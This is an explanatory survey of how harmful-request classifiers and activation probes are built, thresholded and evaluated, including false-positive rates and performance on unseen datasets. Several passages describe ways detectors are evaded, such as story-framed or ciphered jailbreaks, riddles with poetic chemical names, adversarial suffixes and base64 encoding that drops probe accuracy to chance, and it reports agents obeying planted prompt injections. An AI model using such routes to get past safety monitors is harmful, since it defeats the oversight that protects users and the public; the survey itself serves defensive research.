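# Harmful-request classifiers and activation probes: how well they generalise and how often they flag harmless requests

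## How harmful-request classifiers and activation probes work

Harmful-request classifiers are models that read the text of a request to an AI system, or the request together with the system's answer, and label it harmful or harmless. Activation probes are small classifiers that do the same job using a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. Developers of large language models use both to screen traffic. Both must catch harmful requests unlike their training examples and let through the far more numerous harmless requests, including those that look alarming.

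### Why developers screen requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get round this training. A jailbreak may put the request in a story, scatter pieces of it through computer code, or ask for the answer in cipher. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current refusal training is not robust enough on its own to stop people who want help with serious attacks. Their team at Google DeepMind therefore adds monitoring, a separate system that checks requests and can trigger a countermeasure before the model answers.

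The Google DeepMind work concerns cyber attacks, where harmful prompts closely resemble questions from people defending their own systems and somewhat resemble everyday programming requests. A monitor that flags more of the attacks (higher recall) will usually also flag more of these legitimate requests (a higher false-positive rate).

### Three kinds of detector

The quickest detector to set up is a second language model. The developer writes a detection prompt, attaches the user's request and reads the model's verdict. To get a score instead of a bare verdict, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities the model assigns to two ready-made continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes. The paper counts a conversation as high-stakes if the model's output could have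 serious real-world consequences, which is a broader category than harmful requests. This kind of detector needs no labelled examples, as Tillman and Mossing (2025) note in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, but each check requires extra passes through a language model.

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard specifically for this use. A developer gives the model a written policy, and it reasons about whether a piece of content breaks that policy, so the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that the model can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI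 says it has used up to 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning in recent launches.

A guard model is a harmful-request classifier that its makers have published for others to use. Most are language models trained further on labelled requests and answers. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built Llama Guard 3 from its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while WildGuard started as Mistral-7B and was trained on 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt–response pairs in 13 risk categories. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a much smaller guard and reports that its results are competitive with those of models 23 to 90 times its size.

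OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from what the content labelled unsafe has in common. If the training examples leave out a kind of harm or link harm to an incidental feature, the classifier has no other information to correct the error.

An activation probe doesn't need to process the text separately, because it does a little arithmetic on activations the monitored model already computes to answer. Prompted models and guard models normally work from the text alone. The four guards tested in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), including Llama Guard 3, had no access to activations. The table compares the three approaches and includes McKenzie and colleagues' estimates of arithmetic operations per token.

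| Detector | What it reads | What it needs beforehand | Extra operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model (Llama-3.3-70B) | Text, with instructions | A written prompt | about 140 billion |
| Fine-tuned classifier (Llama-3.1-8B) | Text | Labelled examples; retraining of the whole model | about 16 billion |
| Activation probe on Llama-3.3-70B | Activations | Labelled examples; access to the model's internals | 16,384 |

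The probe uses about a millionth of the compute of the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. This assumes that the monitored model is already running and its activations are available, so a customer who can reach a model only through a text interface does not get this saving. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe. Tillman and Mossing tested a hybrid, "prompted probing", in which they asked the model a question about the text and trained the probe on the activations that followed. This requires an extra pass through the model, which an ordinary probe avoids.

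Any of the three can judge a request by itself or together with the answer. The Gemini probes screen only requests, while WildGuard handles requests, answers and refusals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that most open guard models assess an answer only once it is complete, and presents a streaming version that labels the prompt and then each token of the answer as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's "exchange classifier", which also starts with the prompt and then follows the answer, but judges the answer in light of the prompt. It was designed to address a weakness in an earlier system that used separate classifiers for requests and answers. An attacker could write a riddle that used poetic names for chemicals, and the answer would look harmless to a classifier that had not received the riddle.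 A detector that receives the answer has evidence that a request-only detector lacks, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

In a cascade, a classifier that needs little computation screens everything and passes uncertain or suspicious cases to one that needs more. In the Gemini version, the probe classifies requests with very low or very high scores, and a prompted model classifies those in between. Anthropic's probe instead passes on every exchange that scores above a set threshold, so a false alarm at this stage leads to extra computation rather than a refusal.

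### A linear probe, step by step

The model splits the request into $n$ tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of $d$ numbers, called its activations and written $x_j$ for token $j$. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer. McKenzie and colleagues used the activations from layer 31, which they chose by cross-validation on the training data. The Gemini probes also use a middle layer, while Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list. In models of this type, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

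The probe is a list of $d$ weights, $w$. A token's score, $w^\top x_j$, is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the token lies along it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares two ways of finding this direction. The first takes the average activations of examples that have the property and subtracts the average activations of examples that lack it, so that $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. This needs no iterative fitting. The second is logistic regression, which adjusts $w$ to separate the two classes as well as possible.

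Pooling combines a request's token scores into a single score $z$. The system adds a constant $b$, learned in training, and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(z+b) = 1/(1+e^{-(z+b)})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the result exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system flags the request.

Training usually starts from that last number, because the labels mark only whole requests as harmful or harmless, not the tokens that make them so. The loss for each example is $-\ln p$ if the request is harmful and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is harmless, where $p$ is the probe's output, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

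### Pooling, and one alarming word

Three pooling rules recur in the literature. Mean pooling gives every token an equal say:

$$z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Maximum pooling keeps the highest token score and discards the rest:

$$z_{\text{max}} = \max_{j}\; w^\top x_j$$

Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns the weighting. It has two lists of weights, a query $q$ that decides how much each token counts and a value $v$ that does the scoring:

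$$z_{\text{att}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, v^\top x_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q^\top x_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{q^\top x_k}}$$

The shares $a_j$ add up to one. Kramár and colleagues first pass the activations through a small neural network, then apply several query–value pairs to the output and add the results. Their "MultiMax" probe replaces each weighted average with a maximum.

A toy example shows how the choice can reverse a decision. Suppose a user types "Kill frozen process", a harmless request about a program that has hung, and each token has two activations. The weights are $w = (2, -1)$, the constant $b$ is zero, and the threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a pooled score of zero.

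| Token | Activations | Score $2x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | (2, 1) | 3 |
| frozen | (0, 1) | −1 |
| process | (−1, 1) | −3 |

The mean score is $(3 - 1 - 3)/3 = -0.33$, which the sigmoid converts to 0.42, so the request passes. The maximum score is 3, which the sigmoid converts to 0.95, so the system flags the request. The score for "Kill" does not reflect "process", because the model computed the activations for "Kill" before it reached that word, and later words cannot lower the maximum. With attention pooling, the outcome depends on the query. Keeping $v = w$, a query of $(1, 0)$ puts 84% of the weight on "Kill" and gives a pooled score of 2.29, so the system flags the request. The opposite query, $(-1, 0)$, puts most of the weight on "process" and gives −2.27, so the request passes. In practice a developer would train a separate probe for each pooling rule and set its threshold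 separately, which reduces these differences but does not eliminate them.

Text length affects these methods differently. In a text of 100 tokens where 99 score −1 and one alarming word scores 9, the mean is −0.9, so the word barely affects the average. The maximum is 9, however long the text is. If an attention probe's query gives the alarming word a raw value 5 higher than the others, the word gets about 60% of the weight and the pooled score is 5. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same word gets about 1.5% of the weight and the pooled score falls to −0.85, so an attention probe that catches a brief signal in a short text can miss it in a long one.

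Mean pooling misses a harmful request if its only trace is one alarming word buried in harmless material, while maximum pooling raises a false alarm if such a word is used harmlessly. McKenzie and colleagues found both kinds of error in one attention probe. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they deleted "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people could also score lower when combined with a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

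Averaging over a short window is a compromise. A "max of rolling means" probe computes the mean score of every run of $T$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest:

$$z_{\text{roll}} = \max_{i}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w^\top x_{i+t}$$

With a window of 16 tokens, the isolated word in the example above yields at most $(9 - 15)/16 = -0.38$ and does not trigger a flag. A harmful sentence whose 16 tokens each score 2 yields 2, however long the surrounding text is. Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens in training because otherwise a single token with an unusually high score could cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

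Last-token pooling uses only $w^\top x_n$, because the final token's activations can contain information from all the tokens before it. It performed consistently poorly in the high-stakes experiments, but Tillman and Mossing found it substantially better than a mean of normalised activations on different tasks with a version of GPT-4o.

### The usual training data

A probe or classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples it is trained on. In research on harmful requests, those examples usually come from public datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use this common set-up in *False Sense of Security*. Their harmful requests come from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongReject, MaliciousInstruct, ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval, which all test whether models refuse. Their harmless requests come from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions,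 and from SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, which contain factual questions. They drew at most 500 examples from each dataset, paired one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset, and held back a fifth of the data for testing. Their probe was a standard linear classifier that used the last layer's activations at the last token.

In an invented example, the harmful request is "Write a step-by-step guide for stealing a coworker's banking password" and the harmless one is "Suggest four vegetables that grow well in a shady garden". The requests differ in harmfulness, but also in topic (crime and banking versus gardening), in wording (only the first contains "stealing") and in the answer requested (a long set of instructions versus a short list). A weight vector that responds to any of these differences will classify both requests correctly. If the two datasets consistently differ in the same way,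 it will also do well on the held-back fifth of the data.

"Write a step-by-step guide for protecting a banking password" shares its topic and form with the theft request, and a classifier can't learn how to label it from the vegetable question. The toy probe has the same difficulty with "Kill frozen process". If that request had been in the training data with the label "harmless", the maximum-pooling probe would have had a loss of about 3.05 on it, compared with 0.54 for the mean-pooling probe, and training would have lowered the score for "Kill". Without harmless examples like this, training doesn't make that correction.

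Some developers choose their harmless examples with this in mind. Kramár and colleagues train on random user traffic and on "hard negatives", harmless requests that closely resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. McKenzie and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-4o directly for artificial high-stakes and low-stakes messages, particular words distinguished the two. They instead had it invent situations first and then write messages in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also used a simple word-counting classifier to remove examples dominated by such words. Even so, phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the probe's score when the situation was serious.

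## Recall, false positives and the choice of threshold

A detector's score has no effect on a user until the developer chooses a threshold. Four counts describe the outcome. True positives (TP) are harmful requests the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful requests it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless requests it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless requests it lets through.

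### What each measure answers

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of harmful requests does the detector flag? |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of harmless requests does it flag? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the flagged requests are harmful? |
| AUROC | Share of harmful–harmless pairs in the right order | How often does a harmful request outscore a harmless one? |
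| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at the threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests | How many harmful requests does the detector catch on a fixed budget of false alarms? |

Recall uses only harmful requests and the false-positive rate uses only harmless ones, so neither changes merely because harmful requests become rarer. Precision does change, because it uses both.

AUROC needs no threshold. If $S^+$ is the score of a random harmful request and $S^-$ the score of a random harmless one, then

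$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means that every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, including thresholds no developer would use, such as one that flags half of all harmless requests.

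Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is a single point on that curve. The developer scores a set of harmless requests, finds the score that only 1% of them exceed, and measures recall with that score as the threshold.

Detectors can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four chat models and 12 families of jailbreak. One of them, MTK, compares a request's activations at each layer with those of known harmful and harmless examples. On Llama-3-8B, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.938 for an ordinary linear probe. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, MTK caught 74% of the attacks and the probe 68%, averaged over the families. At 1%, MTK caught 17% and the probe 42%, the best result in the study at that level.

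Suppose, for example, that 5% of harmless requests score above every attack and the other 95% score below every attack. AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless requests lies above all the attacks and catches none. MTK came close to this pattern on Llama-2 with attacks that append an adversarial suffix, a string of text chosen to stop the model from refusing. AUROC was 0.942, and recall rose from 11% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% to 100% at a rate of 7.6%.

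In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reports a similar gap for a probe that monitors AI agents. The probe predicted whether an agent would obey an instruction that an attacker had planted in the material it was reading. Its AUROC was 0.92, but with a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases before the test, and so labels it as having too little data.

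### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has a recall of 90%.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, someone reviewing the flags would read about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one. At 0.05% the figure is between five and six. For a share $\pi$ of harmful requests, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

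$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The base-rate fallacy is ignoring $\pi$ and assuming that an alarm from an accurate detector is probably right. Test sets can lead people into this mistake because they contain a far higher proportion of harmful requests than a typical service would receive. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) has about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. On that mixture, the detector with 90% recall and 1% false positives would have a precision of almost 99%.

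*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before an AI system carries them out, recalculates precision as if 8% of cases were harmful. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. None of the models it tested met both conditions. If 8% of cases are harmful, a monitor that misses 25% of them can meet the precision condition with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8%. If 100 in a million requests are harmful, the same monitor could raise only about 32 false alarms and still meet that condition, a false-positive rate of 0.0032%.

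Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a system checks a harmless conversation $n$ times, each with false-positive rate $p$, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$. As Gao calculates, a rate of 5% per check becomes 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. A rate of 0.05% per check would reach about 1% after twenty. Checks on the same conversation are unlikely to be fully independent, and without independence the chance can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or to 100%, if $np$ exceeds that). A published rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states whether it applies to a request, a conversation or a user.

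### Ranking loss and threshold shift

Suppose a developer has set a threshold of 5, which worked well on familiar data. In a new domain, four harmless requests score 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7, and four harmful ones score 7.2, 8, 8.5 and 9. Every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so AUROC is 1.0. But all the harmless requests score above 5, so the false-positive rate is 100%.

This is threshold shift, because the scores still separate the two classes and moving the threshold to 7.1 removes every error. If the last harmless request scored 8.2 instead of 7, it would outscore two harmful requests, and AUROC would fall to 14/16, or 0.875. Any threshold would then either flag that harmless request or miss at least two harmful ones. This is ranking loss, which the developer can repair only by changing the scores, for example with different training data or a different probe.

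To tell a misplaced threshold from ranking loss, a developer can choose a new threshold on some labelled examples from the new domain and measure the error on others. Schwarz (2026) did this in *The Entanglement Wall* for five probes, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23–33%. Most of that error reflects ranking loss, meaning that the probes scored some harmless requests above harmful ones.

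*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gives a fairly clear example of threshold shift. It fitted an activation-based compliance detector and a threshold in each of 20 domains, then applied both in every other domain. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. Thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate gave a median rate of 7% in other domains, but 26–31% at the 95th percentile. A developer who checked only one or two new domains could easily miss those with high false-positive rates.

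Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report more mixed evidence in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They trained an attention-based score on the BeaverTails dataset and applied it to another dataset, WildJailbreak. AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.559, when they kept the threshold at 0.5. Choosing a new threshold with labelled WildJailbreak examples raised F1 to 0.664.

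Luo and colleagues conclude that a threshold chosen on one dataset stops working on another before the scores stop ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. But F1 also depends on the share of harmful requests, which differed between the datasets. When they reweighted both datasets to equal shares and chose the threshold on the reweighted original data, F1 on WildJailbreak was 0.790, against 0.796 for the best possible threshold. For this score, much of the apparent threshold failure came from the mix of requests and a poorly chosen cut-off. The gap remained larger for two other kinds of score after the same correction. In a further test, they encoded both harmful and harmless requests in base64 or a simple cipher, and AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, a level at which no threshold is useful.

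### Catching a fixed share of harmful examples

One way to set a threshold is to decide what share of known harmful requests the detector must catch. Schwarz took 100 harmful requests not used to fit the probes and set each probe's threshold at the fifth percentile of its scores on them, aiming for 95% recall. On further harmful requests from the same dataset, recall was 94–98%.

This calculation doesn't use harmless requests, so the false-positive rate can be almost any value. The same thresholds flagged 0–1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public test of over-blocking, but 69–99% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs.

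The rule makes more sense in the first stage of a cascade, where a false alarm leads only to extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues used a version of it in an early cascade. They set the threshold so that the first classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system).

### Fixing the flag rate on ordinary conversations

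A developer can instead decide what share of ordinary conversations the detector may flag. To compare their probes and classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. This requires no labels, provided nearly all the conversations are harmless. Because each detector flags the same share of ordinary conversations, they can be compared by how many attacks they catch.

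A classifier's false-positive rate in use depends heavily on the conversations used to set its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues first set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a set of curated everyday instructions. On harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, the same thresholds gave false-positive rates of 12–27% for MTK and 12–20% for the linear probe, depending on the chat model. When they reset the probe's threshold on real prompts, its average recall dropped from 77–95% to 40–71%. Much of the earlier recall had depended on a threshold that flagged more harmless requests than the developer had planned for.

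A threshold can also miss too many harmful requests. When Luo and colleagues set a threshold from harmless requests alone, recall on WildJailbreak fell to 3%, compared with 25% for a threshold chosen with knowledge of the new data.

Low rates also require many examples. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless requests. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all harmless requests score above some level, the chance that none of the $m$ does so is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than $\alpha$, the developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

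$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Gao gives a minimum of 59 harmless requests for a 5% false-positive rate. The same formula gives 299 for 1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. Meeting these minimums does not guarantee any level of recall, since the highest harmless score may be above the scores of most attacks. The formula also assumes that the calibration requests are independent, so ten rewordings of one prompt do not count as ten requests, and that future harmless requests come from the same population as the calibration set.

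The same limit applies when a developer tests a threshold. Schwarz points out that XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the smallest non-zero false-positive rate it can measure is 0.4%. When a probe flagged none of them, the 95% confidence interval for that rate still reached 1.5%.

### Weighing one error against another

The Gemini team at Google DeepMind used a weighted sum. Kramár and colleagues measured an error rate $E_i$ on each validation dataset, gave it a weight $w_i$, and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average:

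$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i w_i\,E_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights are 50 for flagging harmless traffic unrelated to cyber security, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a hard negative, meaning a legitimate security question. One extra percentage point of false positives on unrelated traffic therefore counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false positives on legitimate security questions. These weights reflect a value judgement that people doing unrelated work should almost never trigger the monitor, while people with legitimate security questions may trigger it occasionally.

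The weights apply to rates, not to numbers of requests. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 requests, and 10 percentage points of missed attacks is 10 requests. At that base rate, the weights of 50 and 5 treat one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

The weight of 2 did not affect the threshold, because the validation data contained only short attacks and unrelated harmless prompts. The hard negatives appeared in training and in the final test. The rule therefore balanced missed attacks against false positives on unrelated prompts, without accounting for the false-positive rate on security questions.

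An earlier version of the rule gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The table compares the test results of the same probe design under both weights.

| Test result | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short security hard negatives flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Multi-turn security hard negatives flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
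| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

When the formula is applied to the rates for unrelated prompts and short attacks, the better column depends on the weight. With a weight of 5, the left-hand column scores 1.4% and the right-hand column 1.7%, so the left is better. With a weight of 1, the scores are 0.9% and 0.5%, so the right is better. Kramár and colleagues judged the miss rates under the lower weight to be extremely high and changed the weight. Some of the difference may come from the selection of training runs, because they also used the weighted score to pick the best of 100 runs for each probe.

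### Flag rates on live traffic

On live traffic a developer knows how many requests the system flagged but usually not how many of them were harmful. The flag rate divides all flags, right and wrong, by all requests:

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system refused 0.05% of queries. In the example of a million requests, that would be 500 flags. If 90 of them were correct, the false-positive rate would be 0.041%, and if none were, it would be 0.05%. When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the false-positive rate for that traffic, but the developer cannot tell from it how many flags were correct or how many attacks got through. If 0.2% of requests were harmful, a system that flagged 0.05% of traffic would have a recall of at most 25%, even if every flag was correct.

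A detector that flags little of random traffic can still flag a large share of the requests from a small group of users. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests come from biologists and security researchers doing legitimate work. A detector that flagged half of those requests and no others would have an overall flag rate of 0.05%.

Measured false-positive rates vary with the kind of harmless prompt tested. The Gemini probe in the left-hand column above flagged security hard negatives about 10 to 16 times as often as unrelated prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, flagged 0.3% of unrelated prompts and 14% to 20% of the hard negatives. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their separate text classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, but found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

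Gao describes a stricter rule that would require the false-positive rate to stay within the limit for each group of users or type of task separately. Each group would then need its own labelled harmless requests, at least 299 for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. Gao does not claim to meet this standard for the agent monitor, because several task groups in the test had too few examples.

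## Tests on datasets the detector has not seen

Recall and false-positive rates describe how a detector performs on the data used to measure them. Requests in real use differ from that data in several ways, and a detector can handle one kind of difference well and another badly.

### Kinds of shift

| Shift | What is new in the test data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | Who or what wrote the requests, and how they are formatted and labelled | Train on AdvBench, test on HarmBench |
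| New harm category | The kind of harm | Train on hacking and weapons, test on blackmail |
| New language | The language | Train on English, test on Yoruba |
| New length | The number of tokens | Train on single sentences, test on ten-page documents |
| New conversation form | The arrangement of the text | Train on single questions, test on long exchanges or the output of a software tool |

An unseen dataset usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. A doctor's notes differ from a chat request in source, length and form, so a low AUROC on the notes doesn't show which difference caused it.

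An ordinary train–test split measures none of these shifts. The researcher pools all the datasets, shuffles them and holds back a random part for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher does this five times, so that every example serves once as test data. If dataset $i$ supplies a share $\pi_i$ of the pool and its examples follow the distribution $P_i$, the training part and the test part are both random samples from the same mixture:

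$$P = \sum_i \pi_i P_i$$

The result estimates the error on further requests from $P$, with the same sources, languages and formats in the same proportions.

In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation with $K$ datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the researcher trains a detector $f_{-i}$ on every dataset except $D_i$, tests it on $D_i$, and repeats this for each $i$. The difference between this result and the cross-validation result measures how much the detector gained from training on other examples from the same source.

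A random split can hide a probe's reliance on something other than the user's request. Mosscap, for example, is a collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. In the benchmark described below, every Mosscap prompt is labelled "malicious" and comes with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which states the password and forbids revealing it. A probe can therefore classify held-back Mosscap prompts correctly by detecting the system prompt alone.

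### Leave-one-dataset-out on 18 datasets

Max Fomin ran this comparison in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Only 920 of the roughly 49,000 malicious examples come from datasets of plain harmful requests (AdvBench and HarmBench). Most of the others are jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as an email. Five datasets, including Dolly's everyday instructions and company emails from Enron, contain only harmless examples, but none is a collection of hard negatives. The detector was a logistic-regression probe on the activations of a single token, normally the last one in the user's message.

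| Probed model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on Mosscap was 99.5% when the training data included other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it included none. On SafeGuard, a mixed set of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench prompts but 43% of HarmBench prompts. Its false-positive rate was 0.4% on Dolly and 17.4% on the Enron emails.

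Small changes in the set-up had large effects on recall. When Fomin took the activations four tokens later, at the end of the chat template, recall on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65%, while recall on a set of email injections fell from 71% to 29%. On InjecAgent, a dataset with instructions planted in tool outputs, recall was 99% with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Qwen-3.5-2B. A good result on one unfamiliar dataset, or with one model, is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

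Accuracy still fell by a weighted average of 12.5 points when Fomin tested five datasets that contain both classes in substantial numbers. The gap therefore does not come only from datasets in which every example has the same label, where any sign of the source also reveals the label.

The pooled AUROC ranks scores from 17 probes, one for each round (two datasets with the same system prompt count as one), in a single list. If one probe's scores are all a little too high, the pooled AUROC falls even if that probe ranks its own test set perfectly. Part of the gap may therefore be threshold shift. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, which is consistent with this. But ranking also got worse, since AUROC within BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables, was only 0.655.

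The test may also have been slightly too easy on harmless prompts. About 10.5% of the benchmark consists of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, so a held-out harmless dataset could share prompts with the training data. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap.

A harsher version of the test leaves a whole category of attack out of training. Removing both AdvBench and HarmBench lowered recall on the two together from 71% to 45%. The same step lowered recall by about one point for jailbreaks and injections. Fomin attributes the large drop to AdvBench and HarmBench being close in activation space, which makes each good training data for the other. Because these categories are types of attack rather than topics, the test doesn't show whether a detector trained on requests about hacking and weapons would catch one about blackmail.

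### Features tied to one dataset

A second classifier, trained to name the dataset an example came from, was right 89% of the time using the same activations. Fomin then looked for the features responsible with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, each of which ideally stands for one concept. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing, the feature's retention is

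$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever dataset is missing. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. If a retention below 0.5 marks a feature as a shortcut, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

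The experiments don't support the conclusion that these shortcuts cause the gap. Setting all 14 shortcut features to zero changed AUROC by 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried gained more than 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, which is that probes learn trigger words and patterns of instruction.

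### A direction fitted on 200 prompts

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports much better results from far less data. The training set was 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, with another 50 of each used to choose the layer. The 12 probed models are small (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) and include versions that other developers had modified to remove the tendency to refuse.

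For each of a layer's activation numbers separately, the method takes the highest value across the tokens, which gives one list $x$ per request. It then looks for the direction $w$ that puts as many harmful–harmless pairs as possible in the right order:

$$\hat{U}(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i,j} \sigma\big(w^\top (x_i^+ - x_j^-)\big)$$

This is AUROC with the sigmoid $\sigma$ in place of a yes-or-no count, so that training can improve it gradually. Averaged over the models, AUROC was 0.982 and recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 79.7%. A plain difference of means had almost the same AUROC (0.975) but a lower recall (70.6%).

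Before fitting anything, Llorente-Saguer stripped final punctuation from all prompts, because every AdvBench request ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca request does. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Other differences between the two sources, such as topic and phrasing, remained.

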